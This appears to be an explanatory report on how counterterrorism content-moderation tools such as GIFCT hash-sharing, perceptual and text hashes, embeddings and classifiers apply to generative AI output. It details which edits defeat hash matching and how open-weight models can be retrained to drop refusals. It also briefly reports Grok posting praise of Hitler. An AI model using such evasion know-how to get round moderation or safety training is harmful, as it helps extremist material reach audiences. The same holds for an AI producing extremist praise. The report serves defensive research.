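# Applying counterterrorism content moderation frameworks to the outputs of generative AI

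## How platforms classify terrorist content and what a generative model changes

Terrorist and violent extremist content (TVEC) is material that platforms or laws restrict because terrorists or violent extremists made it or because it supports them. The term covers execution videos, recruitment magazines, bomb-making manuals and, on many platforms, memes that celebrate a massacre. Since 2016 the larger online companies have built shared tools to deal with this material. They keep databases of hashes (short strings of digits computed from a file, which let a company recognise the file again without storing it), consult lists of terrorist groups, label content by type, and follow agreed procedures in the hours after an attack. They built these tools for files and posts that users upload, but generative AI models can produce the same kinds of material on request, as text, images, audio or video.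 Several AI companies now belong to the body that runs the shared tools.

Terrorist and violent extremist content (TVEC) has no agreed definition because terrorism itself has none. UN members have negotiated over a comprehensive convention against terrorism for more than two decades and still disagree about whether it should cover national liberation movements and state armed forces. "Violent extremism" is even vaguer, since it usually includes people who support violence for a cause but haven't committed any. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), the industry body behind the shared hash database, acknowledges that no universal definition exists, so it limits the database to entries that fit a taxonomy of original producers, types of content and severity of harm (GIFCT, 2023).

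### Who made it, and what it does

That taxonomy combines two questions that platforms ask about a suspect post. One is who made it. Companies that ask this check the producer against their own list or a designation list, which is an official list of groups or people that a state or the UN treats as terrorist. If the producer is listed, the content hardly matters. Two GIFCT staff members, Saltman and Gilmour (2025), write in *Artificial Intelligence* that material from known terrorist networks would break GIFCT members' rules whether or not it was violent. In *Coordinating Through Chaos*, Ayad (2026) found an Islamic State video with scenes from the Eid holiday on Instagram, where it had more than 111,000 views. The video is forbidden solely because of who made it.

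List-based classification is quick and spares moderators from judging ideology, but its coverage is incomplete. Saltman and Gilmour point out that many violent extremist groups are not on any government's list, and a lone attacker may not belong to any group.

Platforms also classify content by what it does. A behavioural label marks a post as glorifying an attack, recruiting, or giving instructions, whoever made it. These labels cover posts by unlisted groups and lone admirers, but they require more judgement because a reader has to decide what a post is for. The same ten seconds of attack footage can be propaganda on one account and evidence on a human rights group's page. Most disputes about moderation therefore arise over behavioural labels.

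Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017 to do some of this work together. According to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, GIFCT had 39 member platforms at the end of 2025, including 19 in social media, 14 in video streaming and five in artificial intelligence (a company can be counted in more than one category). A record seven companies joined that year: Anthropic, SoundCloud, Roblox, TikTok, GitHub, Snap and 4D Hype. X, which co-founded GIFCT as Twitter, left the same year to concentrate on its internal trust and safety work.

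GIFCT's membership conditions still reflect the business of hosting content. An applicant must publish a rule against terrorist or violent extremist activity, accept user reports and appeals, show interest in technical tools such as the hash database, and issue regular transparency reports that include takedown numbers. It must also commit to the UN's principles on business and human rights and support civil society groups that work against extremism. An AI developer can meet all these conditions, but takedown numbers reveal little about a service where most material is never posted. Membership also does not guarantee that a company's AI safety work treats terrorism as a separate category. GNET (2026), GIFCT's academic research arm, observes that Microsoft takes part in GIFCT's incident responses, yet the company's agreements with British and American government institutes for testing advanced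 models do not appear to include extremism as a distinct threat.

### From upload to prompt

Suppose a user uploads a clip of an attack to a video site. The clip is finished before the company sees it. Software can compare it with known hashes, search the frames for a group's logo, sort any accompanying text into categories, and estimate whether the account belongs to someone the site has banned. If the clip gets through, some viewers report it. A reviewer then decides whether to remove the clip or the account, and the user can appeal. The company can also share the clip's hash so that other platforms can find their own copies.

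A chatbot has no clip at the start of the process, only a request for one.

| Stage | Social platform | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Before any user arrives | The company writes rules and loads hashes of known files | The developer chooses training data, trains the model to refuse some requests, and tests it |
| What the user submits | A finished item | A request, which a filter can block or alter |
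| What the company examines | The item itself, often against earlier copies | The request, the conversation so far, and an output that did not exist a moment ago |
| Who sees the result | Other users, who can report it | Often only the person who asked for it |
| What the company can do | Remove the item, suspend the account | Refuse, cut off the answer, suspend the account |
| What follows | Copies reappear and the company matches them | The user may post the output on a platform, where the platform's own tools take over |

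Saltman and Gilmour make a similar distinction. In their view, platforms that host AI-made material can keep using many of their established measures, while AI providers need new ways to categorise threats and govern a model's responses. One example is a prompt filter, which screens a request before it reaches the model and can rewrite violent wording to make it harmless. Another is a contextual guardrail, which operates in the model itself and takes earlier messages into account, so the model can refuse when a series of questions begins to look like an attempt to get a recipe for explosives. Social platforms have nothing comparable because they receive a user's content only after it is complete.

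After a year of meetings between companies, officials and researchers, GIFCT's AI working group (2025) described the limits of these extra points of control. Before launch, developers rely on red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker to find weak spots, but its quality "varies drastically". Teaching a model about extremism takes complex and sensitive datasets. Filters on prompts and outputs work unevenly across languages and sometimes block lawful speech. A provider that promises its users privacy gives up some of its ability to watch for misuse. The group concluded that, overall, such measures can rarely stop a determined person.

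Most of the chatbot column no longer applies to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer still controls the original training but sees no prompts, outputs or accounts, and users can retrain the model to answer requests it once refused. The next company that can act is the platform where someone posts the output.

### Assumptions that stop holding

Hash-matching depends on a fixed file. Generative models return variable responses, as Saltman and Gilmour note, so two people who type the same words may receive different pictures, neither of which has a hash in any database. A person can also use a model to make many altered versions of an old propaganda video. Text raises a further difficulty because a company may need to judge a whole conversation in which no single message breaks a rule. Such a conversation fits what GIFCT's working group calls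 "activity", which it separates from content. Activity is online conduct that may leave no content behind, and a company has to assess it from other signals, such as interactions or direct messages.

List-based classification also depends on identifying who produced the content, which is unclear for a chatbot's output. The model is on no designation list, and the user may have no connection with any group. Social platforms already face this problem. *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, describes AI-made videos of Zahran Hashim, who led the Islamic State-linked bombings that killed 269 people in Sri Lanka in 2019. The videos show him working as a DJ or attending football matches. Some of the people who post such clips support Islamic State or al-Qaeda, some belong to online fandoms of mass killers, and others only want to provoke.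 Because no organisation commissioned the videos, moderators cannot classify them by producer, but they can readily see from the content that the videos celebrate a mass murderer.

Platform moderation also depends on an audience. Many reports come from other users, and the harm a company wants to prevent is mostly a post's effect on the people who see it. A private chat with a chatbot has one reader, who asked for the material and is unlikely to report it. Some chatbot output is public, however. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting praise of Adolf Hitler on X. James Stevenson, writing for the British security research centre CREST, uses the episode to distinguish public chatbots from "closed-loop" private ones. Grok's posts had a large audience, so users could report them and X could remove them in the usual way.

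A generative model's output has no human speaker. When a platform removes a post that glorifies an attack, it treats the post as someone's statement and can suspend that person. When a user asks a chatbot for a speech praising a bomber, the user has written a request, and the praise comes from a system with no allegiance to anyone. The user might be a novelist, a researcher or a recruiter. Platform moderators also face unclear motives, but they usually judge a public act, while the AI provider has to decide before anyone has published anything.

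### How much generated material researchers have found

The practical importance of this depends partly on how much extremist material people make with AI. Tech Against Terrorism's *Early Terrorist Adoption of Generative AI* gives an early count from 2023, when the monitoring organisation archived over 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorist and violent extremist spaces. They included posters by a pro-al-Qaeda outlet and a messaging channel full of pro-Nazi images, apparently made with an app from Google's store. The organisation called this "tentative experimentation". Its companion explainer, *Terrorist Use of Generative AI*, adds that extremists mainly used the tools to speed up existing work, and that the archive held only a fraction of what existed. Because there is no estimate of the total, the count does not show whether such material was common or rare.

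The newest count is smaller and more detailed. Over six months in 2026, ISD researchers found 150 AI-made jihadist videos on TikTok, posted by 71 accounts and viewed more than 5.4 million times in total. They searched for attackers' names and for hashtags used by fans of mass killers, and after they had watched five such videos, TikTok began to recommend more. On 2 September, 42 of the accounts were still active, but by 8 September none were. Because the researchers searched specifically for AI-made videos, their figures cannot show what share of all jihadist content is AI-made.

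The synthetic videos averaged about 36,000 views each. Ayad, also at ISD, had earlier described an Islamic State support outlet on Facebook whose 126 videos were cut mostly from official propaganda. Those videos drew a little over 600,000 views between October 2025 and January 2026, or roughly 5,000 each. The platforms differ and keyword searches tend to turn up popular videos, so the gap proves little about the effect of AI itself, but it is some evidence that audiences don't ignore synthetic videos.

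Other recent studies describe the range of extremists using generative AI but do not give totals. In VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky found AI images and videos among Salafi-jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and nihilistic networks. Jihadist supporters mostly avoid gore and human faces and favour lions and horsemen, while the extreme right has depicted the Christchurch mosque attacker on a child's pink bicycle. Macdonald and Czerwinsky think such images are harder for companies to detect because they are banal.

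Some of what monitors collect as extremist content is not TVEC. Violence Prevention Network's *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026), a German monitoring study, includes a far-right account's idealised picture of motherhood and a diagram about "chemtrails" from a conspiracist account with over 410,000 followers. The study also describes the images only as presumably AI-made. A total of "extremist AI content" therefore depends on what monitors count as extremist and what they count as AI-generated.

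David Wells, a former head of research at the UN's counterterrorism directorate, finds that terrorists and extremists have been slow to adopt AI. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) calls adoption "largely ad hoc and experimental" and cites one of the few available percentages: between January and May 2025, AI content featured in around 2% of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities. An Islamic State branch used AI newsreaders in 2024, but the practice did not become established. Wells contrasts this with organised criminals, who quickly took up AI for fraud and fake identities. Lack of skill doesn't explain the difference well, because the tools are cheap and easy to use. Neither does moderation, which would have to be stopping AI propaganda while letting ordinary propaganda through. Wells suspects that many groups find their existing methods good enough.

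Ayad's study of about 500 Islamic State accounts, channels and websites fits that suspicion. Supporters had experimented with AI newscasts and reviving dead ideologues on video, but the tactics that got them past moderation had not changed. One TikTok account drew more than 283,000 views with snippets of official videos from the group's early years. V.S. Subrahmanian takes a middle position in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), expecting lower barriers to propaganda and recruitment but no overnight transformation.

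Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge disagrees most sharply with earlier analysis of terrorists' use of AI. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises her study as finding that both main factions had adopted AI faster and more systematically than that analysis suggested. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports that her interviewees described years of use, but mainly for help with weapons, tactics and security. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* likewise identifies at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI.

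Juelich's findings and Wells's 2% can both be right because they concern different things. Wells's figure is a share of public posts by one country's far right on one platform in early 2025. The ISD count shows that at least one youth subculture had moved well beyond experimenting with AI by September 2026. Neither Wells's figure nor the ISD count could include an answer that a fighter reads on a phone and never posts. If such conversations leave any record outside the user's device, the AI provider usually holds it.

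## Hash-sharing and generated images, video and audio

Companies use GIFCT's hash-sharing database (HSDB) to find copies of known files, but a newly generated picture may not be a copy of one. How much this weakens the database depends on the kind of hash a company uses and on how a person uses the generative model.

### From one company's find to another's decision

Suppose a moderator at company A finds an execution video. The company computes a hash of the video and adds labels for the type of content and any terrorist group involved. If the entry fits GIFCT's taxonomy, the hash enters the database without any data about the user who posted the video. Later, someone uploads the same video to company B, whose software hashes the upload and finds company A's entry in the database. In the sequence GIFCT sets out, company B then sends the upload to a human reviewer, who confirms the match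 and acts under company B's own policies.

Adding a hash does not remove anything from another member's platform, and company B may decide that its rules allow the video. GIFCT does not tell members how to use the hashes, so a company could also remove every match without having a reviewer check it.

At the end of 2025, the HSDB held about 2.4 million hashes for about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts from PDFs. That is nearly six hashes per item, presumably because members hash several versions of an item or use several algorithms. Most entries carry a behavioural label, usually for glorification. Members can record whether they agree with an entry, but only about 2% of hashes had any feedback.

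Hashes also come from outside GIFCT. Tech Against Terrorism runs the Terrorist Content Analytics Platform, on which analysts verify terrorist material and alert the companies hosting it. Tech Against Terrorism's director, Adam Hadley, told CTC Sentinel (2025) that the organisation had added tools to archive and hash what the analysts find.

### What counts as a match

The database accepts two kinds of hash. Cryptographic hashes, such as MD5 and SHA-256, identify exact copies. Changing a single bit of a file changes its hash completely, so saving a JPEG as a PNG is enough to prevent a match. Perceptual hashes change little when an image or video changes little, so companies can use them to find near-copies. The main examples in the HSDB are PDQ for images and TMK for video, both of which Facebook made open source in 2019. Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching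 Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, said Facebook was already using them to hash terrorist propaganda and sharing the results through GIFCT.

According to the documentation for one implementation, pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), PDQ shrinks a picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels, converts it to grey, and smooths it down to a grid of 64 by 64 values. A discrete cosine transform then represents that grid as a mixture of wave patterns of light and dark, from broad to fine. PDQ keeps the 256 broadest patterns and records a 1 for each pattern whose strength is above the median and a 0 for each of the others. The resulting 256 bits record roughly where the picture is light and dark, and contain nothing about who or what is in it.

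Software compares two pictures by counting the positions at which their hashes differ, a number called the Hamming distance. The strings 1011 and 1001 differ in one position, so their distance is 1. Meta recommends treating two PDQ hashes as a match if they differ in 31 bits or fewer. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by Australian police and university researchers, used a threshold of 30. The choice between 30 and 31 hardly matters, because PDQ distances between good-quality images are nearly always even numbers.

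The hashes of unrelated pictures should differ in about half their bits. McKeown and Buchanan (2022) confirmed this in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* using about 50 million random pairs of Flickr photographs, whose PDQ hashes differed in 128 bits on average. If each bit were random and independent, the hashes of two unrelated pictures would differ in 31 bits or fewer less than once in 10^36 comparisons. Real photographs are less random than that, and the closest pair differed in only 10 bits, either because two different scenes had a similar layout or because the collection contained near-duplicates.

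McKeown and Buchanan also altered 250,000 of the photographs and compared each with its original. The table shows their averages, converted into bits, alongside an exact copy for comparison.

| Change to the picture | Average number of differing bits (of 256) | PDQ match at 31 bits? | SHA-256 match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Saved as a low-quality JPEG | 2 | Almost always | No |
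| Small watermark in the corner | 26 | More often than not | No |
| 5% cut from each side | 83 | Rarely | No |
| 30-pixel black border | 101 | Rarely | No |
| Mirrored | 127 | Almost never | No |
| Replaced with an unrelated picture | 128 | Almost never | No |

The cropped copy still has 81% of the original's pixels, and most viewers would take it for the same picture. Company B would still miss it, because cropping moves everything relative to the frame and so changes all the wave patterns at once. Dalins and colleagues found the same weakness in about 226,000 images from child abuse investigations, where removing less than 5% of a picture could push it past the threshold.

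Some of these failures can be fixed. PDQ can produce eight hashes of each picture, covering its rotations and mirror images, so it can match flipped copies. This helps less with crops, where even the closest of the eight hashes was about 57 bits from the original on average. To catch them, a company would have to raise its threshold to nearly 60 and accept more false matches. McKeown (2025), in *Beyond Hamming Distance Exploring Spatial Encoding in Perceptual Hashes*, points out that counting the differing bits discards their positions, which might help to separate altered copies from unrelated pictures.

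Cropping changes hashes made by neural networks less. Apple's NeuralHash changed about 6% of its bits under the crop in the table, compared with 33% for PDQ. However, McKeown and Buchanan cite earlier work in which researchers deliberately fooled NeuralHash. Moving the HSDB to a new kind of hash would also be laborious, because members would have to compute it from the original files, which some no longer have.

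### Altered copies and new pictures

Tech Against Terrorism warned in 2023 that AI-made variations of old and new content "could render these tools obsolete". It used the term "variant recycling" for remaking old propaganda so that its hash no longer matches. Hadley went further in a WIRED interview quoted by The Jerusalem Post, saying that manipulation of images at scale "could well destroy hash-sharing as a solution".

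In *Robust Hashing Meets Inpainting*, Steinebach and Yannikos (2025) tested four perceptual hashes, including Microsoft's PhotoDNA, on inpainting, in which a model replaces a selected part of a picture and blends the new part into the rest. The hashes often failed to register the change, even when it altered the picture's meaning, but reacted strongly to trivial changes such as cropping.

A company searching for copies of known propaganda can still find some that have been altered with generative AI. If someone uses a model to change the flag in an execution photograph, the result may well still match the original's hash. But a match no longer shows that two pictures mean the same thing. A parody of a propaganda poster could match the poster, and Steinebach and Yannikos warn that such false matches could overload a detection system.

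They did not test PDQ, but the watermark results give a rough idea of how it might behave. McKeown and Buchanan's small watermark changed 26 bits on average, which is just within the threshold. The police researchers used a larger, opaque logo, a quarter the size of the picture's shorter side, and slightly more than half of those images failed to match. A crowd photo with one inpainted face would therefore probably still match, but a picture with a new background probably would not. A match is even less likely if a model redraws the whole picture and moves the figures.

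Hash-matching should miss a wholly new picture in the same style. If a supporter asks a model for a lion under a black banner, in the manner of an Islamic State poster, the new picture's hash should differ from that of every poster in the database by about 128 bits, as any unrelated picture's would. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* reproduces a diagram from Facebook that helps to explain why. The diagram places MD5 and SHA-256 at the "exact" end of a scale, PDQ and PhotoDNA in a "syntactic" group that compares visual structure, and machine-learning methods at the "semantic" end. Recognising a style or a message requires the semantic methods. Steinebach likewise notes that PhotoDNA and similar hashes cannot detect material that nobody has yet identified and added to a database.

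Hadley's warning is therefore convincing for new pictures, but less so for altered copies, because people could easily evade hashes before generative AI. After the Christchurch mosque attacks in 2019, Facebook found 800 visually distinct versions of the attacker's video within days. Companies hashed the versions as they found them, and the HSDB's label for that attack now covers about 90,800 hashes. Generative AI makes variants easier to produce, though mirroring a picture already takes almost no effort. It makes a bigger difference when a thousand supporters each generate their own poster.

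Hashing remains useful when people repost a generated item. Platforms could hash the AI-made videos of Zahran Hashim, for example, like any other video. It is less clear that the videos would qualify for the database, because GIFCT's taxonomy also considers the producer, and an anonymous teenager who makes such a clip may be neither a terrorist nor a violent extremist.

### Video and audio

TMK extends the PDQ method to video. It resamples a video to 15 frames per second, computes a description of each frame, and combines the descriptions into averages over time. To match two videos, software first compares a short overall average of each. If the similarity score reaches 0.7, it compares a longer set of averages that also reflects the order of events, and this score must also reach 0.7.

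Dalins and colleagues tested TMK on 3,366 videos. It recognised copies after changes of format, size and bitrate, but was unlikely to detect them when more than 20% of the picture had been cropped away. Adding a five-second title screen at the start also greatly reduced its performance. Anyone with ordinary editing software can make these last two changes.

Meta also publishes a simpler method, vPDQ, which hashes individual frames and counts how many similar ones two videos share. It should suit videos that mix generated and real footage. If an AI newsreader introduces a genuine Islamic State clip, the clip's frames can still match, but a fully synthetic video has no genuine frames to match.

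GIFCT's count of distinct items does not include audio, though the organisation planned to have a group of members look at audio analysis in 2026. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) describes an existing system, eGLYPH, which Hany Farid, who also developed PhotoDNA, created to hash terrorist content. It can compare two audio files or two videos by finding the longest unbroken stretch their hashes share. A company could use a similar system to find a known chant inside a longer recording.

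Generated songs present the same difficulty as generated posters. CREST's *Technology Evolves the Tactics Preparing for the Rise of Terrorist AI Harms* gives the example of "Southport Saga", a xenophobic song with AI-generated vocals that someone made with the music tool Suno. An audio hash could find reposts of that recording but would probably miss the same lyrics set to a different tune. To find those, a company would need to transcribe the lyrics and examine the text.

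### Where an AI provider could use the database

The members that GIFCT lists as connected or connecting to the HSDB focus mainly on user-generated content. The list includes Google and Microsoft, which also develop generative models, but not Anthropic. An AI provider could compare known hashes with the images users upload, its training data, or the images its model generates.

Checking the files users upload to a model against a hash database is closest to what platforms already do. A user who wants to recycle an old propaganda poster may start by uploading it, when the file may still be an exact copy. A match would show only that the poster is known, not why the user uploaded it, since a researcher might upload the same file to have its caption translated. A provider could still use the match as a reason to look more closely at the request.

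In March 2025 Australia's online safety regulator published Google's answers to a compulsory questionnaire covering April 2023 to February 2024 (eSafety Commissioner, *Basic Online Safety Expectations*, 2025). During that time Google compared images uploaded to its chatbot Gemini with hashes of known child sexual abuse material but not with hashes of known TVEC, although it used hashes from GIFCT on YouTube and on its file-storage service, Drive. Google said that it relied instead on a classifier trained to find policy violations, including TVEC, in uploaded images. A classifier can catch new material, which a hash cannot, but it may miss a known file that a hash would identify with near certainty.

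The regulator also criticised Google for using only cryptographic hashes to detect TVEC, since these miss edited copies. The eSafety Commissioner published an addendum in July 2025, after Google supplied more information in May. Google said it had also used its own partial-matching tool on videos shared through the consumer version of Drive. The criticism therefore applies only to YouTube, where Google said it had also used machine-learning classifiers to find variations and new material. The addendum did not change the finding about uploads to Gemini.

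The addendum changed the meaning of the report's most striking number. The March version said that Google received 258 user reports of suspected AI-generated TVEC from Gemini. According to the addendum, Google had reviewed those reports under its policies on "dangerous content", a broader category that includes TVEC. Google also could not say how many of the reports were correct. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much TVEC Gemini produced, especially since users who ask for such material are unlikely to report it.

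The number of images in a training dataset need not prevent hash-matching. *MONET* (2026), which presents an open dataset for training image generators, used an older perceptual hash called pHash to remove more than 21 million duplicates. At looser thresholds, pHash grouped unrelated images with similar layouts, and it made some of these errors even when only one of the 64 bits differed. PDQ's longer hash should reduce these errors. Developers of an open dataset would still need access to the HSDB, which GIFCT restricts to members that have completed an information-sharing agreement.

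It is also debatable whether developers should remove all such material from training data. Google told the Australian regulator that it used hashes to remove child sexual abuse material from Gemini's training data, but for TVEC it described filtering web addresses known to carry violating content. It said that, outside certain categories such as child abuse, it keeps some harmful material so that the model can recognise it and respond appropriately. A model trained without Islamic State posters may be worse at refusing requests to make them.

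Checking generated images against the HSDB would achieve the least, because an image would match only if the model had reproduced a known picture or changed it slightly. Google used classifiers to block unsafe responses and had people review suspicious responses from a sample.

An AI provider could instead become a source of hashes. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes a system that compares a picture with stored hashes to check whether a particular provider's model made it. The hashes come from a neural network that tolerates cropping and changes of colour. If moderators found a generated recruitment poster on a social platform, the provider could use its stored hashes to confirm the poster's origin, and GIFCT members could share a hash of it. Providers would have to keep a hash of every image they generate, and the arrangement would not cover open-weight models.

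### Secrecy, wrongful matches and reform

Outsiders cannot check what is in the HSDB. *Do You See What I See?* criticised GIFCT in 2022 for not opening the database to independent review or audit. An auditor would need more than the hashes, because a 256-bit string doesn't show whether the original was a beheading or a news report about one. The original files stay with the members, which delete them after different retention periods.

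If GIFCT published its full list of hashes, an extremist could test an edited video against it before posting. People might also be able to reconstruct the original material from the hashes. GIFCT says no one can do this, but *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) challenges that assumption for perceptual hashes. Both risks are reasons not to publish the hashes openly, but they are much weaker reasons to deny a trusted auditor access to a sample of hashes and the files behind them.

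Without such checks, a mistake at one company can spread to others. *Outside Looking In* (2022) warns that a provider may treat a false match as abusive content, and therefore calls it crucial that people can challenge the result. Company B's reviewer can easily reject a match between two pictures that only share a layout. The reviewer will find it harder to spot an error when a human rights group posts the same footage as evidence, because the hash is identical and company A's label doesn't show why the group posted it.

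GIFCT has responded to some of this criticism. VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* records that a GIFCT working group examined the criteria for including material. START, an American research consortium on terrorism, helped produce recommendations on transparency and accuracy, which GIFCT was to implement during 2025. According to GIFCT's report for that year, a member company may withdraw a hash because it finds that the entry doesn't fit the taxonomy, another member objects, or it learns that a group has begun to use the material differently. It may also withdraw a hash because it no longer has the original file, which it needs to check a disputed label.

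The feedback system is the most direct test of the database's accuracy so far. Members agreed with the labels and inclusion criteria in the vast majority of cases, which is mildly reassuring, but their feedback covered only 2% of the database, or about 48,000 hashes. GIFCT does not describe these as a random sample, and the companies giving the feedback also add the hashes to the database.

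## Detecting newly written text

Text makes up a tiny part of the HSDB. GIFCT's latest count is about 200 items, the same figure Thorley (2023) gave in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* almost three years earlier. This is partly because the database at first accepted only images and videos, nearly all of them from groups on the UN sanctions list (GIFCT, 2021, *Broadening the GIFCT Hash-Sharing Database Taxonomy*). The Christchurch attacker's manifesto did not qualify because it was text and its author did not belong to a listed group, although the man who attacked a Walmart in El Paso months later cited it as an inspiration. GIFCT has since accepted attackers' manifestos.

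Text is also hard to moderate automatically. In 2021 some GIFCT members did not scan it at all, while others searched for fixed phrases, used machine learning or had people check it. GIFCT warned that false positives can become more common as texts get shorter, which matters for chatbots because many of their answers are only a few sentences long. In 2020 Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse of the Middlebury Institute had already shown that GPT-3, an early large language model, could produce extremist text from a few examples.

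### What a text hash compares

GIFCT hashes the text inside PDFs with a method based on TLSH, a locality-sensitive hash from the security company Trend Micro. Similar files get similar hashes, as with PDQ for images. *Using Randomization to Attack Similarity Digests* (Oliver, Forman and Cheng) describes how TLSH works. The software slides a small window along the text, sorts the short combinations of characters it finds into buckets, and counts the combinations in each bucket. It then finds the quartiles of those counts, the three values that divide the buckets into four equal groups. The body of the hash records each bucket's group in two bits, and a header adds the text's length, a checksum and information about the quartiles.

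To compare two texts, software adds up the differences between their hashes. Near-identical texts score close to 0, and very different ones can score over 1,000. The recommended threshold for a match is 100, but a company should adjust that threshold to its own material.

If a supporter copies a manifesto into a new PDF, the file's SHA-256 hash changes, but the TLSH distance should be close to 0 because the words are the same. A new title and a few altered sentences barely affect the counts in a long document. When Oliver and colleagues made many random edits to 500 text and web files, TLSH still matched about four in five of the files under 10,000 bytes (roughly 1,600 words of plain English) and all of those over 40,000 bytes.

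A thorough paraphrase is much harder to match because the new words bring new combinations of characters. TLSH does not measure meaning, so it should treat the paraphrase much like any other document on the same subject. A translation shares even less with its original, and when the translation is from Arabic into English, even the alphabet is different. Well before chatbots could do the work, Islamic State supporters were translating infographics from the group's newsletter, *al-Naba*, into English, French, Italian and Russian within hours of the Arabic release. A company would need a separate hash for each version. In *Considerations of the Impacts of Generative AI on Online Terrorism and Extremism*, Engler (2023) expected language models to virtually remove the shortage of skilled translators that had held such groups back.

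If someone asks a chatbot for a new speech with the manifesto's message, there is no earlier text to match. An AI provider could still use TLSH to check whether a user has pasted in a known manifesto or a model has recited one. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) notes that language models have a strong capacity to memorise training texts word for word, so recitation is a real possibility. The method would work best on long passages.

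### Similarity of meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that a neural network computes from a text. Training places texts with similar meanings close together, so a paraphrase should land near its original, and so should a translation if the network handles both languages. Software usually compares two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by the cosine of the angle between them:

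similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they have little in common. A company could embed its collection of known propaganda, compare each new text with it, and flag any text that scores above a chosen threshold.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, provide a rough measure of how well this works on real posts. They took 1,000 posts that the social network Bluesky had labelled under its rules, then searched more than a billion posts for the 1,000 unlabelled ones closest in meaning. Human annotators judged that 34.6% of these broke the rules, about thirteen times the 2.7% rate among posts chosen at random, but nearly two in three did not break the rules. The search excluded posts that Bluesky had already labelled, so the hit rate could be higher without that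 restriction. Bluesky's labels cover sexual images and rudeness as well as threats, so the result is only a loose guide to extremist text.

The main weakness of embeddings is that they mix a text's subject with its attitude. A speech praising a bomber and a sermon condemning him share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so their embeddings may be close together. A generated text that applies a familiar extremist argument to this week's news may be further from the known propaganda than the sermon is. Embeddings are therefore more useful for choosing which texts to review more closely than for deciding what to block.

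### Classifiers trained on extremist posts

A trained classifier takes a text and returns a label or a score. Its developers collect thousands of posts, have people label them, and adjust the model until its labels mostly match the human ones. Researchers then test it on posts it has not seen. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are prohibited, and recall is the share of prohibited texts that are flagged. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 is the average F1 across categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

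In *Beyond Dataset Creation*, Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2024) trained a multilingual classifier using a dataset of about 7,800 posts from social media, Telegram and forums. The classifier sorted posts into five levels by how strongly they called for action, with a macro-F1 of 64.6% in English, 65.7% in French and 59.4% in Arabic. Most of the English and French posts were far-right while most of the Arabic ones were jihadist, so the lower Arabic score could reflect the language, the ideology or both.

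Detection is difficult partly because annotators disagree about what counts as a call to violence, and any classifier a company buys will partly reflect its annotators' views. A contractor labelled the posts first, and two trained linguists then relabelled the French posts and many of the English ones. Agreement among the annotators on calls to action was 0.43 in French and only 0.13 in English, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The choice of annotator also changed the classifier's apparent accuracy. A model trained on the contractor's French labels scored 65.7% against those labels but 52.6% against the majority's.

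Training on more extremist writing helps somewhat. De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, gave the same kind of model extra training on millions of posts from two forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels, before training it on Riabi and colleagues' labelled dataset. The best English score for detecting calls to action rose from 64.6% to 69.0%. Posts from Incels improved results even though the labelled posts were mainly jihadist and far-right, which suggests that different extremist communities write in some similar ways. The gains were smaller in French, probably because the forum posts were mostly in English.

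The same researchers tested seven general-purpose language models on the forums' private vocabulary. The best, Llama 3.3, had an F1 score of 80.0% for identifying Incels terms and 64.4% for Stormfront terms. Many Incels terms reuse fragments such as "-cel" and "-maxx", which makes them easier to identify, and without them the Incels score fell to 71.0%. In one example, the model interpreted "going ER" as extreme emotional distress, when on the forum it means committing a mass murder of women. Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7% of Incels terms when given only the term and an explanation of what in-group language is, and 90.3% when given fuller instructions and ten posts containing the term. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may recognize more of the slang, though the slang also keeps changing.

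Generated text may not look like the posts in these datasets. A user can ask a chatbot for a polished essay with no slang, and a classifier that learned to rely on slang could miss it. Generated text can also differ in the opposite direction. Riabi and colleagues had an older model without safety training write radical posts in the voices of invented people, and some of the posts relied heavily on stereotyped keywords. A provider would therefore need to test a classifier on its own model's outputs, in each language, before trusting a score measured on forum posts. Engler notes that classification is much weaker in languages that are scarce in training data, such as Urdu and Amharic.

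### Language models given a written policy

A company can also write its rules in ordinary language, give them to a language model and ask whether a text breaks them. The model returns a label, often with its reasoning, and the company can change a rule without collecting thousands of new examples. The model can also return a score. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for this method, includes a format in which the model gives a category and a risk score from 0 to 100. *XGUARD* (2025) uses a model to grade extremist text from 0 to 4, with neutral comment on inequality at 0, praise for martyrs at 3 and a call to join a plot against a regime at 4. A provider could block text with the highest grades and send text with middle grades for review.

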